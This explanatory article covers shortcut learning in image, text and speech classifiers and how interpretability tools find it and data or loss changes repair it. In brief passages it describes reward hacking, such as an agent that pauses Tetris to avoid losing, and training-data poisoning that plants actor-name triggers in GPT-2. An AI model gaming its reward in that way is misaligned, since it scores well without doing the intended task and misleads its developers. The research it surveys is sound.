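# Using interpretability findings to repair training data and remove shortcut learning

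## What shortcut learning is and how a repair proceeds

In shortcut learning, a machine-learning model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is irrelevant to the task. An image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on and then miss a cow on a beach. In a more serious case, a network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but poorly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scans, and could guess fairly well from that because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered such failures from across machine learning and argued that many of them share this cause.

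Interpretability methods help researchers work out what a trained network computes and which parts of its input affect the result. Researchers can use these methods to find a shortcut, trace it to the training data, and change the data or the training so that the model stops learning it. This practice began with image and text classifiers and has since spread to large language models. The main difficulty is that a model that can no longer use one shortcut may learn another that nobody has found yet, instead of the intended task.

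### Shortcuts, core features and groups

The problem goes by several names, including spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans features (Hans was a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the questioner's face). *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify this vocabulary, gives a formal definition. A task maps input features to a target, and only some of those features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other input feature is spurious, and the model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on one.

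A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in training but is not part of the intended task, and the *core feature* is the property on which the answer should depend. A cue can match the label in every training example and still be a shortcut. A shortcut can also have any origin, though the origin affects what one can do about it. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds, so a water background predicts "waterbird" in the world as well as in the dataset. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how someone collected them. More careful collection could remove the signature but would leave most of the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds.

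Training data alone often doesn't specify which cue developers intend a model to use. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could therefore separate the classes, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would use shape, but the network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters varied the positions.

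To measure this sort of failure, researchers divide the examples into *groups* by class and by whether the shortcut is present, so two classes and one shortcut make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, usually one where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made this set-up standard with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds.

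### A watermark that predicts the class

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, half from class A and half from class B. A watermark appears on 2% of the class A images and 98% of the class B images. A classifier learns to use only the watermark, predicting "B" when it is present and "A" when it is absent.

| Group | Images | Accuracy of the watermark reader |
|---|---|---|
| A, no watermark | 490 | 100% |
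| A, watermark | 10 | 0% |
| B, no watermark | 10 | 0% |
| B, watermark | 490 | 100% |

On ordinary test data, with the same proportions, the classifier scores 98%. On a balanced test set, where the four groups are equally large, it scores 50%, no better than chance. It scores 0% on the two minority groups.

Developers normally hold back part of their data as a validation set and keep the version of the model that scores best on it. If that set comes from the same source as the training data, it has the same 98-to-2 split, and the watermark reader scores 98% there too. Choosing by validation score can therefore favor the faulty model. A classifier that ignores the watermark and judges the core feature correctly 95% of the time in every group would lose to the watermark reader on this validation set, 95% to 98%, but beat it on a balanced set, 95% to 50%. Collecting more data from the same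 source would not change these scores.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built real datasets with these proportions. In one, the task was to tell smiling from unsmiling celebrities, and the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark in the corner, which was bold on most smiling faces and faint on most others. The trained classifier scored 94.0% on validation data, 51.3% on a balanced test set and 7.3% on its worst group. The validation set held 200 images, with only two for each minority group. Measured accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it would have told even a developer who knew about the watermark very little. Worst-group accuracy was higher, at 38.2%, when the task was hair colour and the shortcut was the person's gender, a subtler cue, at the same proportions. This fits the common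 finding that networks tend to rely on the predictive cue that is simplest to fit.

Training accuracy doesn't reliably reveal a shortcut either. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds training set had 4,795 images, of which only 56 showed waterbirds on land. A standard network classified every training group perfectly, because a large network can memorise a few dozen exceptions. On new images, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% on the worst group.

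### Tools for looking inside

An *attribution map* scores each pixel or word by how much it contributed to one prediction. Delzer and Bender computed such maps for their smile classifier. On one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth correctly counted towards "not smiling", but the watermark counted against that label.

Most other tools work on *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. A layer with 500 units turns each photograph into a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. A *concept direction* is a direction in that space along which some property that people understand varies. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found one for pacemakers in chest X-rays. They trained a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of X-rays with a pacemaker from those without, and used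 its weights as the direction. To score a new image, they multiplied its activations by the direction, entry by entry, and added up the results. Ranking images by this score revealed pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels. Directions from later layers picked out pacemakers, but those from early layers did not.

A *probe* is a small classifier, or a single vector, used to predict a property from a network's activations. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, researchers froze networks they had trained to diagnose disease, fitted a new output to each, and could then predict a patient's age, sex and race. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) measured how accurately a probe could predict age from a model for effusion (fluid around the lungs). The probe's average error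 was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean and 6.4 for a network built to predict age. The activations therefore contained some information about age, though it was faint, but a probe cannot show whether the diagnosis depends on that information.

Single units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller model that rewrites the activations as a longer list of *features*, few of them active on any one input, in the hope that each will correspond to one recognisable thing. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, trained on data in which gender correlated with profession. The paper examined the SAE features the classifier depended on, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task (some promoted female-associated language),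 and switched those off. The classifier's dependence on gender almost disappeared.

### Language models and reward hacking

A large language model first learns to predict text and then goes through post-training, which shapes how it responds to people. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers give the model prompts with example responses and train it to imitate them. Other methods use *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt and two responses. A person or another model marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on such pairs. For each response, it computes the ratio of the probability the model now assigns to the probability a fixed copy of the starting model assigns. It then adjusts the model to increase this ratio for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The calculation does not include the reason for the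 choice. If the chosen responses in a dataset are mostly the longer ones, length predicts the label just as the watermark did.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own behaviour and a reward function scores it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Geirhos and colleagues cite an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing, and they treat such cases as shortcut learning where the shortcut lies in the reward function. Reward hacking resembles other shortcut learning because the model follows a rule that earns a full or nearly full score without doing the intended task.

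The labels in the watermark dataset are correct, so a developer can collect more images like the 20 out of 1,000 that the watermark reader gets wrong, or give those images more weight. In the paused game, the reward itself is wrong, because the model loses nothing by pausing. There is no neglected group of examples from which the model could learn better, so somebody has to change the reward or the environment. A reinforcement learner also generates its own training data, and may come across loopholes that no inspection of a fixed dataset would have revealed. Preference pairs can have both kinds of fault. An annotator may rightly prefer an answer that happens to be long, or may wrongly prefer one because it flatters.

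### The repair in five steps

Pahde and colleagues organise the repair of medical classifiers as a cycle of four steps: reveal the unwanted behaviour, build a representation of it inside the model, revise the model, and evaluate it again. Their experts judge whether a behaviour is valid during the first of these. That judgement deserves a step of its own, and so does the check that the model really uses the cue. For the watermark, the sequence would run like this:

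1. **Find a suspect cue.** Attribution maps light up in the corner of many class B images.
2. **Confirm that the model uses it.** Paste the watermark onto clean class A images and see whether the predictions flip.
3. **Decide whether the cue is illegitimate.** The task is to recognise what the photograph shows, and the watermark is no part of that.
4. **Change the data or the training.** Add class A images with watermarks and class B images without, or penalise the model for responding to the watermark.
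5. **Test the new model.** Measure accuracy in every group, and look for whatever cue may have taken the watermark's place.

The second step is necessary even when the first finds strong evidence of a shortcut. Brown and colleagues examined a model for skin conditions that seemed to be using age as a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model's activations contained considerable information about age, and the model detected acne less reliably in older patients. But when the researchers trained versions of the model with more or less age information in their activations, the amount of age information correlated only weakly with the unevenness in detection, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Age may still have contributed, but a repair aimed at it might well have failed.

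### Why the third step needs a person

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on later X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, had a radiologist review the errors of a pneumothorax classifier, and many of the cases it had missed had no drain. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence from two datasets that classifiers give higher scores for pneumothorax when a drain is visible, whether or not the patient has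 the condition.

This is good evidence that such models rely on the drain. Whether they should depends on what the hospital wants the model for. If it wants to catch new cases, relying on the drain is harmful, because patients who have one are already being treated, and the untreated patients are the ones in danger. If it wants to sort an archive of old X-rays by diagnosis, the drain is good evidence, and removing it would make the tool worse. The images, activations and attribution maps would be identical in both cases.

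The location of a cue doesn't establish whether it is a shortcut either. In *Mask of Truth*, models trained and tested on chest X-rays with the lungs blanked out still reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 for effusion, which is a strong reason to suspect a shortcut. For an enlarged heart, though, the relevant evidence is outside the lungs.

It is harder to judge whether a patient's age is a shortcut than whether a chest drain is, because using age may be partly legitimate. Many diseases become more common with age, and a doctor would take it into account. Brown and colleagues propose calling an effect of age a shortcut when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and they let the user decide what counts as considerable. Reducing the age information in their effusion model made its results slightly fairer but lowered its overall performance, and someone has to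 judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

Researchers do not agree on a general rule for such decisions. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews the grounds on which 287 papers call a correlation spurious. The most common ground, in 44% of papers, was that the correlation fails to hold in new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it causes harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). Only 12 papers used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays is spurious on all four of the common grounds. For age, the grounds can easily conflict. Age is relevant and a doctor would use it, but its link to a disease may weaken in a younger population, and the errors fall on patients whose age is unusual for their condition.

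Pahde and colleagues accept the same limit for their own methods. Unusual model behaviour may be medically valid but rare, so they want domain experts to review it before anyone removes it. A mistake here affects every later step. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that has lost information about sex or skin tone may diagnose less well. It could still pass any test for whether the cue is gone.

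## Finding a shortcut in a classifier and confirming that the model uses it

An attribution map explains a single prediction, so a dataset of 10,000 photographs yields 10,000 maps, too many for anyone to inspect with equal care. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) automated part of the search with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person has to inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

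### Clustering attribution maps

SpRAy uses maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the model's output score for a class back through the model to the pixels. Each unit divides the amount it holds among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. For example, a unit that holds 10 and received contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 7.5 and 2.5. The pixel scores therefore add up to the output score.

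The analysis then takes four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, for example all the horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Cluster them with spectral clustering, which links each map to the maps most like it and looks for sets that are densely linked inside and sparsely linked to one another.
4. Pick out the interesting clusters. The clustering produces a sorted list of numbers (eigenvalues), and a large jump between two neighbours in the list indicates well-separated clusters, which a person then inspects.

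Because the clustering uses the maps rather than the photographs, it can separate images that the model classifies the same way for different reasons.

The best-known result concerns Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) recounts that the organisers collected the photographs automatically from Flickr and that many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. The tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and neither organisers nor contestants noticed it for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model that is not a deep neural network. The horse maps fell into four clusters. The model relied on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright tag in the remaining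 two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

The researchers then tested whether the model depended on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". They also examined a deep network that they had fine-tuned on the same dataset, including the tagged horses. This network did not depend on the tag. Its map covered the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag barely changed its output.

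Researchers had seen the tag in individual maps before SpRAy existed, so the horse case shows that the method can find a known shortcut. The aeroplane case is better evidence that it can find a new one. The deep network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, continuing the sky, and the network had learned to use it. People had looked through the maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. SpRAy showed unusually distinct clusters for aeroplanes, which led the researchers to the padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

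*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extends SpRAy to ImageNet, which has hundreds of classes and more than a million images. It also explains why accidental shortcuts are harder to find than backdoors, which are cues planted by an attacker. An attacker typically adds the cue to images from other classes and changes their labels, so those images look out of place in their new class. A tagged horse picture is harder to spot because it does show a horse. The model can use the horse and the tag together, so the tag has a weaker influence and the image doesn't stand out. SpRAy's clusters can also supply group labels for a later repair, but a person still has to decide what each cluster means.

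### Finding influential words

In text, the candidate cues are often single words, which a program can list and rank. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) does this for classifiers built on the language model BERT, mostly ones that judge whether a review is positive or negative.

The researchers first looked for words that influence the model. A BERT classifier collects information from the text at one special position, and its attention scores indicate how heavily that position draws on each word. The researchers averaged each word's scores across the dataset, weighted by the model's confidence in its answer. Some very rare words scored high by chance, so the researchers subtracted a penalty that is larger for rarer words.

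The resulting list mixes genuine words such as "terrific" with shortcuts such as "Spielberg". To separate them, the researchers ran the same model on a second dataset and compared the rankings. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, whereas "Spielberg" should matter only for films. But "delicious" also matters in only one of the two, and it is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive. In the last stage, the researchers therefore replaced each suspect word with synonyms. A model that relies on the sentence's meaning should give the same answer, so a large change in accuracy marks the word as a shortcut. In a complaint about a product that let bread go stale, replacing one instance of "bread" with "loaf" changed the model's answer from negative to positive.

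Three crowd workers then judged each word. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they accepted as shortcuts.

| Reviews | Influence only | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen goods (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Each stage helped or did no harm, but two thirds of the final film list were still false alarms. The kitchen list did well partly because it was full of brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart. The workers judged whether a word determines the sentiment of its sentence, so their answers show that a word is irrelevant to the task, but only the synonym test gives evidence about whether the model relies on it.

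Wang and colleagues also tried a case where they knew the cue in advance. The task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in a dataset from which earlier researchers had removed nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians. Six of the top ten words on the list were gendered, such as "she" and "his", and the top 50 included nine of the twelve gendered words the researchers were looking for. Researchers dispute whether attention scores show what a model uses, but Wang and colleagues got much the same results on reviews with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. For preference data, where the cue may be a style rather than a word, researchers search with SAE features.

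### Following a name through the model

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a cue of known strength and traced how a model processed it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another actor's name into a few negative ones. About 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name.

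That was enough to lower the model's accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points when a misleading name appeared. On positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% with the "negative" actor's name. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "positive" actor's name. The average drop was 72 points when the names were in 1% of the training reviews, and still 11 points when they were in 0.1%.

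To locate the cause, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on a review with the planted name, then on the same review with a random name of the same length, and stored the activations from the second run. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If the output changed, that component carried some of the name's effect. A few attention heads near the end of the network, which copy information from one position in the text to another, had most of the direct effect on the answer. These heads used information that earlier layers, especially the first, had attached to the name.

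In GPT-2, each position can use only the words up to that point, so the network computes the information it attaches to the name without the rest of the review. The heads then copy that information directly to the answer. Patching this pathway alone into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the loss on positive reviews and 69% of the corresponding gain on negative ones. The pathway is a large part of the mechanism, but other components also contribute.

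The researchers turned the finding into a search method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label, and gives each word (strictly, each token) this score:

score of a word = sum over the selected heads of (attention to the word × label difference)

The label difference is how much the information copied from that word raises one label's score relative to the other's. If a head gives a name 0.6 of its attention, and the information it copies from the name favors "negative" by 5 points, the head adds 3 points (0.6 × 5) towards "negative" to the name's score.

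HTA and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two kinds of name, which makes it easier to set a threshold. It also needs one run of the model per review, while LIME needs 3,000 because it changes the text many times and fits a simple model to the results.

Switching off the selected heads cut the average loss from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. Accuracy on positive reviews with the misleading name came within a point of normal, but accuracy on negative ones was still 11 points short. Eshuijs and colleagues tested the method only on actors' names, and they expect it to work less well when a model uses the whole text. Information about the sentence may then collect at its last token, and HTA would attribute the prediction to a full stop.

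### A cue in the recording

Some shortcuts come from how researchers collected the data. The Pitt corpus, the largest public dataset for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, includes recordings of patients and healthy people describing the same drawing. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a speech network on these recordings and reached 97.2% accuracy. The same method scored 81% on a Mandarin dataset with the same task, and 80.7% and 77.7% on two datasets made from Pitt recordings after other researchers had removed noise and evened out the volume.

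The gap made the researchers suspicious, and they looked for the cause without attribution maps. They trained a model on the participants' speech alone and tested it on the interviewers' speech from the same kind of session. It still identified which interviewers had been talking to a patient with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin data. Then they joined the silent stretches of each recording and trained a model only on those. Its accuracy was 98.9%, higher than with the speech included, compared with 57.3% for the Mandarin silences.

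High accuracy from a model trained only on silences proves that the silences contain a cue, but not that a model trained on whole recordings uses it, since that model can also use the speech. Cleaning the audio gives better evidence. After the researchers removed steady background noise and normalised the volume, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings. The same cleaning left the Mandarin result almost unchanged, at 80.7%, so it probably had not destroyed much useful speech. Liu and colleagues attribute the cue to background noise and other recording conditions, though they don't isolate a single source.

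### Readable and used

The same distinction applies inside a network, where a probe may detect a property that the output does not depend on. Suppose a bird classifier has two internal units. One measures the shape of the beak, *b*, and the other, *m*, is 1 when a watermark is present and 0 otherwise. The score for "waterbird" is 3*b* + 0*m*. A probe will detect the watermark perfectly because it can read *m*, but adding a watermark to an unmarked image does not change its score. If the score were 3*b* + 2*m*, the probe would do equally well, but adding the watermark would raise the image's score by 2.

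To tell these two models apart, one has to change the cue and measure the output. One can insert the cue, as with the Ferrari, or remove it, as with the background noise. One can also intervene on the activations, by switching off a component or replacing its activation with one from another input. Similarly, Anders and colleagues measure how quickly the class score changes as the activations move along a concept direction, rather than how well that direction separates images with and without the cue. For the watermark unit, this rate is 0 in the first bird classifier and 2 in the second.

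These tests can mislead. Cutting out a tag leaves a kind of patch that the model may never have seen, and the patch itself could alter the output. Cutting an equal patch from elsewhere in the picture is a sensible control. Switching off a component can make a cue look less important than it is, because later attention heads sometimes compensate. If a concept direction is derived from data where the shortcut and the core feature nearly always occur together, it may contain some of each.

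A model can also use a cue without having learned a shortcut. If a translucent watermark covers part of a cat's face, a good model may need to detect the watermark in order to discount it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira et al., 2026) calls such a cue a suppressor and warns that "correcting" a model that uses one could make it worse. Testing whether adding the watermark shifts predictions towards one particular class can help distinguish the two. A shortcut should cause such a shift, whereas a suppressor on its own carries no information about the class.

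### Can people find a shortcut nobody has told them about?

In the published successes, the researchers often knew the shortcut already or could recognise it at once. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the person looking at the explanations doesn't know what to look for. They used photographs of dog breeds, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, where the task was to estimate the stage of bone development. To create a shortcut, they added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

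They then verified that each model had learned what they intended. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and every class. They therefore knew, for each explanation, whether the model behind it used the signal.

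The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. The first was attribution maps, produced by four methods. The second was concept scores, which measured how sensitive the model was to properties the researchers had named in advance, including the planted signals. The third was a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The tag and the stripes were fairly easy to detect when the researchers knew the signal and applied the methods to images that contained it. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, using a similarity scale on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For the tag, maps from the spurious models scored between 0.47 and 0.88. The blur was much harder to detect, and neither the maps nor the concept scores revealed it reliably, even when the researchers were testing for it.

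The maps also produced false positives. Normal models ignored the tag, but when they processed images with one, their maps still scored between 0.41 and 0.81 against the same ideal. In the dog task, the simplest method gave the normal model a score of 0.76 and the spurious model 0.71. Guided backpropagation was the best method at highlighting the tag when a model used it, but it was also among the most likely to highlight a tag the model ignored. Concept scores were less prone to such errors.

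Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

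| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who saw explanations but got no warning rated the spurious model 3 instead of 4, so they were less confident in it but didn't reject it. Those who saw influential training images were just as lukewarm about the normal model. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model, and that combination nearly told them the answer, since the concept scores covered the planted signal by name.

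Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the similarity measures. They built one artificial explainer that always highlights a planted stripe correctly and another that outputs random noise, and the measures gave both nearly the same score. They propose a test in which a second classifier predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relies on the cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and held back 30 of each for testing. On images of simple shapes, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time from attribution maps and 80% to 89% from influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

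Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut that people miss. But the second classifier had learned from 140 models, and the researchers already knew whether each one used the cue. A developer facing an unknown shortcut has no such set of models, so this result does not refute the practical conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues.

### Why maps highlight cues that the model ignores

Clark and colleagues suggest that the false alarms occur because attribution maps respond largely to whatever stands out in the picture. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the class. The third had no watermarks. The AUC of the models trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where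 the watermark no longer predicted the class, which shows that they had learned the shortcut.

The researchers then put the watermark on test images and compared the maps. With all five attribution methods, the watermarked area received roughly twice the image's average importance, whichever dataset the model had trained on. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the model had trained with a predictive or an uninformative watermark explained 2% or 3%. The watermark received the most importance in models trained without one. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model.

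This is less surprising given how some of these methods work. LRP divides credit among pixels according to their contributions, which typically depend on the pixels' values as well as on what the model has learned. A bright pixel, stored as a large number, can therefore receive more credit than a dark one stored as a number near zero. Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding, so that dark pixels had the large values, and retrained the models. The pictures contained the same information and accuracy was about the same, but two of the methods, including one version of LRP, now gave the watermark less importance than the same area had without it.

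The experiment was limited to one network design and default settings, and it ignored the signs of the scores, although the sign can show which class a region counted towards. The effect of learning the shortcut was statistically clear but far too small to notice on a single map.

### Treating a map as a hypothesis

Clark and colleagues say the horse case needs another look, because maps highlight sharp-edged objects like a copyright tag whether or not the model uses them. Their version of LRP used the same settings as the original. If the map were the only evidence that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, the case would now be weak. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut the tag out and pasted it onto a car, and those results do not depend on any map. The deep network's map also suggests that salience is not the whole explanation, since it highlighted the horse and rider in the same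 dataset. However, that comparison is less controlled than the cat and dog experiment, because the two models were of entirely different kinds.

Developers can reasonably use a map to decide what to test. It can highlight a corner of the picture that nobody had thought about, and a developer can then alter that corner in a few hundred images and count the changed predictions. For visible cues, Adebayo and colleagues similarly recommend starting from a suspected signal, choosing images that contain it, and computing the map for the class that the signal predicts. SpRAy's clusters also need to be tested, because a conspicuous tag might produce a cluster of similar maps even if the model ignored it.

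### Where the search fails

A map of important regions can't single out a cue that covers the whole image. Clark and colleagues trained a model to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. Its AUC was 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. For most methods, the importance assigned to lightness depended mainly on the brightness of the test image and hardly on whether the model had learned the shortcut. One warning sign of such a shortcut is that accuracy drops on data from another source even though the maps look normal. Another is good accuracy on inputs that shouldn't contain the answer, such as silent audio. The developer can then transform the whole input, for example by evening out the brightness or removing noise, and see whether accuracy falls.

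These methods can miss a shortcut that appears in only a few examples. SpRAy relies on patterns that recur in many maps, and Wang and colleagues deliberately rank rare words lower, so a handful of examples is unlikely to form a cluster or reach the top 50. Yet the planted actors' names did serious damage from fewer than 80 reviews. A cue that appears in almost every example of a class is also hard to find. The horse tag stood out because only some of the horse pictures had it. If a watermark appears in 98% of a class, nearly all the maps will look alike and there may be no odd cluster to inspect. The few images without the watermark are the informative ones, and the sign of the shortcut is a handful of confident errors that have something in common. Adding the cue to some images and removing it from others is usually more practical than searching for natural examples.

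The last source of error is the person inspecting the results. Anders and colleagues point out that concept methods can only measure properties that somebody thought to include, while what an examiner finds in individual maps depends on their perception and knowledge. An inspector who suspects a watermark will readily find it highlighted, and one who trusts the model may stop looking after seeing a highlighted tumour. Tumours often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a map might highlight one for that reason alone. One way to expose this bias is to mix in maps from a model trained without the suspected cue and hide which model produced each map. If an inspector reports the shortcut equally often for both models, their reports reflect what is in the images rather than what the model uses.

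## Repairing a classifier once the shortcut is known

A developer who has confirmed that a classifier relies on a shortcut can change the training data, the loss function, the activations, the last layer or individual SAE features. Most of these repairs need labels that record whether each image contains the shortcut, and some also need examples of the minority groups. Others need an expert to mark a region, classify a generated image or judge what an internal feature represents. Developers often choose a repair based on which of these resources they have, before they consider accuracy.

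### Changing the data

The simplest repair is to delete every training example that contains the artefact and retrain from scratch. As Anders and colleagues point out, this also discards any useful information in those examples, and retraining can be very expensive. Deletion makes sense when the artefact is rare and the dataset is large. Losing the fifth of the horse pictures that carry the copyright tag would be tolerable. In the watermark dataset described earlier, where 98% of class B has the mark, deletion would leave 490 photographs of class A and 10 of class B.

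Masking the artefact keeps the rest of the image. In one version, a person inspects explanations during training, and copies of the affected images are added to the training set with noise or another pattern in place of the artefact. This can work for a tag in the corner, but no patch can cover a colour cast or a person's gender. The developer should also mask the same area in images of the other class, or the patch itself will predict the class.

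Rebalancing leaves the images alone and changes how much each group counts. One can keep the smallest group whole and draw equally many images from the others, but if the smallest group has 8 images, four groups yield only 32. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues applied to Waterbirds, uses all the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas Group DRO minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

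minimise, over the model's parameters, the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

In practice, each update uses every group but gives more weight to those with high past losses. A large network can make this weighting ineffective by memorising the 8 images, which reduces their group's training loss to almost nothing. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) and early stopping. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer sets. For groups of 8 and 392 images, the additions are 0.35C and 0.05C, so the small group keeps a larger weight even after the network has fitted it. The method suits a developer who has group labels for all the training and validation images and a fair number of examples in each group.

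No reweighting helps when a minority group is empty. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) fills such groups with generated images. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the procedure starts from the faulty classifier:

1. For each image, generate a counterfactual, a version with a small, realistic change that makes the classifier switch its answer.
2. Show the counterfactual to a teacher, normally a human expert, who decides which class it belongs to.
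3. If the teacher thinks the class has not changed, add the counterfactual to the training set under the original label. Otherwise discard it.
4. Fine-tune the classifier on the enlarged set, or train a new one, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the classifier recognises smiles by a bold watermark. Starting from an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, the generator may change only the watermark, making it bolder. The classifier now labels the face "smiling" and the teacher disagrees, so the image is added to the training set, which lacked unsmiling faces with bold watermarks. If the generator had changed the mouth instead, the teacher would have agreed with the classifier, and the developer would have discarded the image.

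A person has to be able to recognise the change, because tiny amounts of noise can also flip a classifier's answer. The generator therefore makes its changes through a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic images from noise, and uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide them. CFKD needs no group labels and works even when the shortcut matches the class in every training image. But it requires a generator that can handle the images, a lot of computing, and a teacher who can classify the results by eye.

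### Changing the loss

A developer can also keep the data and penalise the model for using the cue. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise a model's input gradients, which measure how quickly its output changes as each pixel or word changes. An expert marks the parts of each input that should not matter. In outline, the training objective becomes:

total loss = classification loss + λ × sum over marked pixels of (input gradient)²

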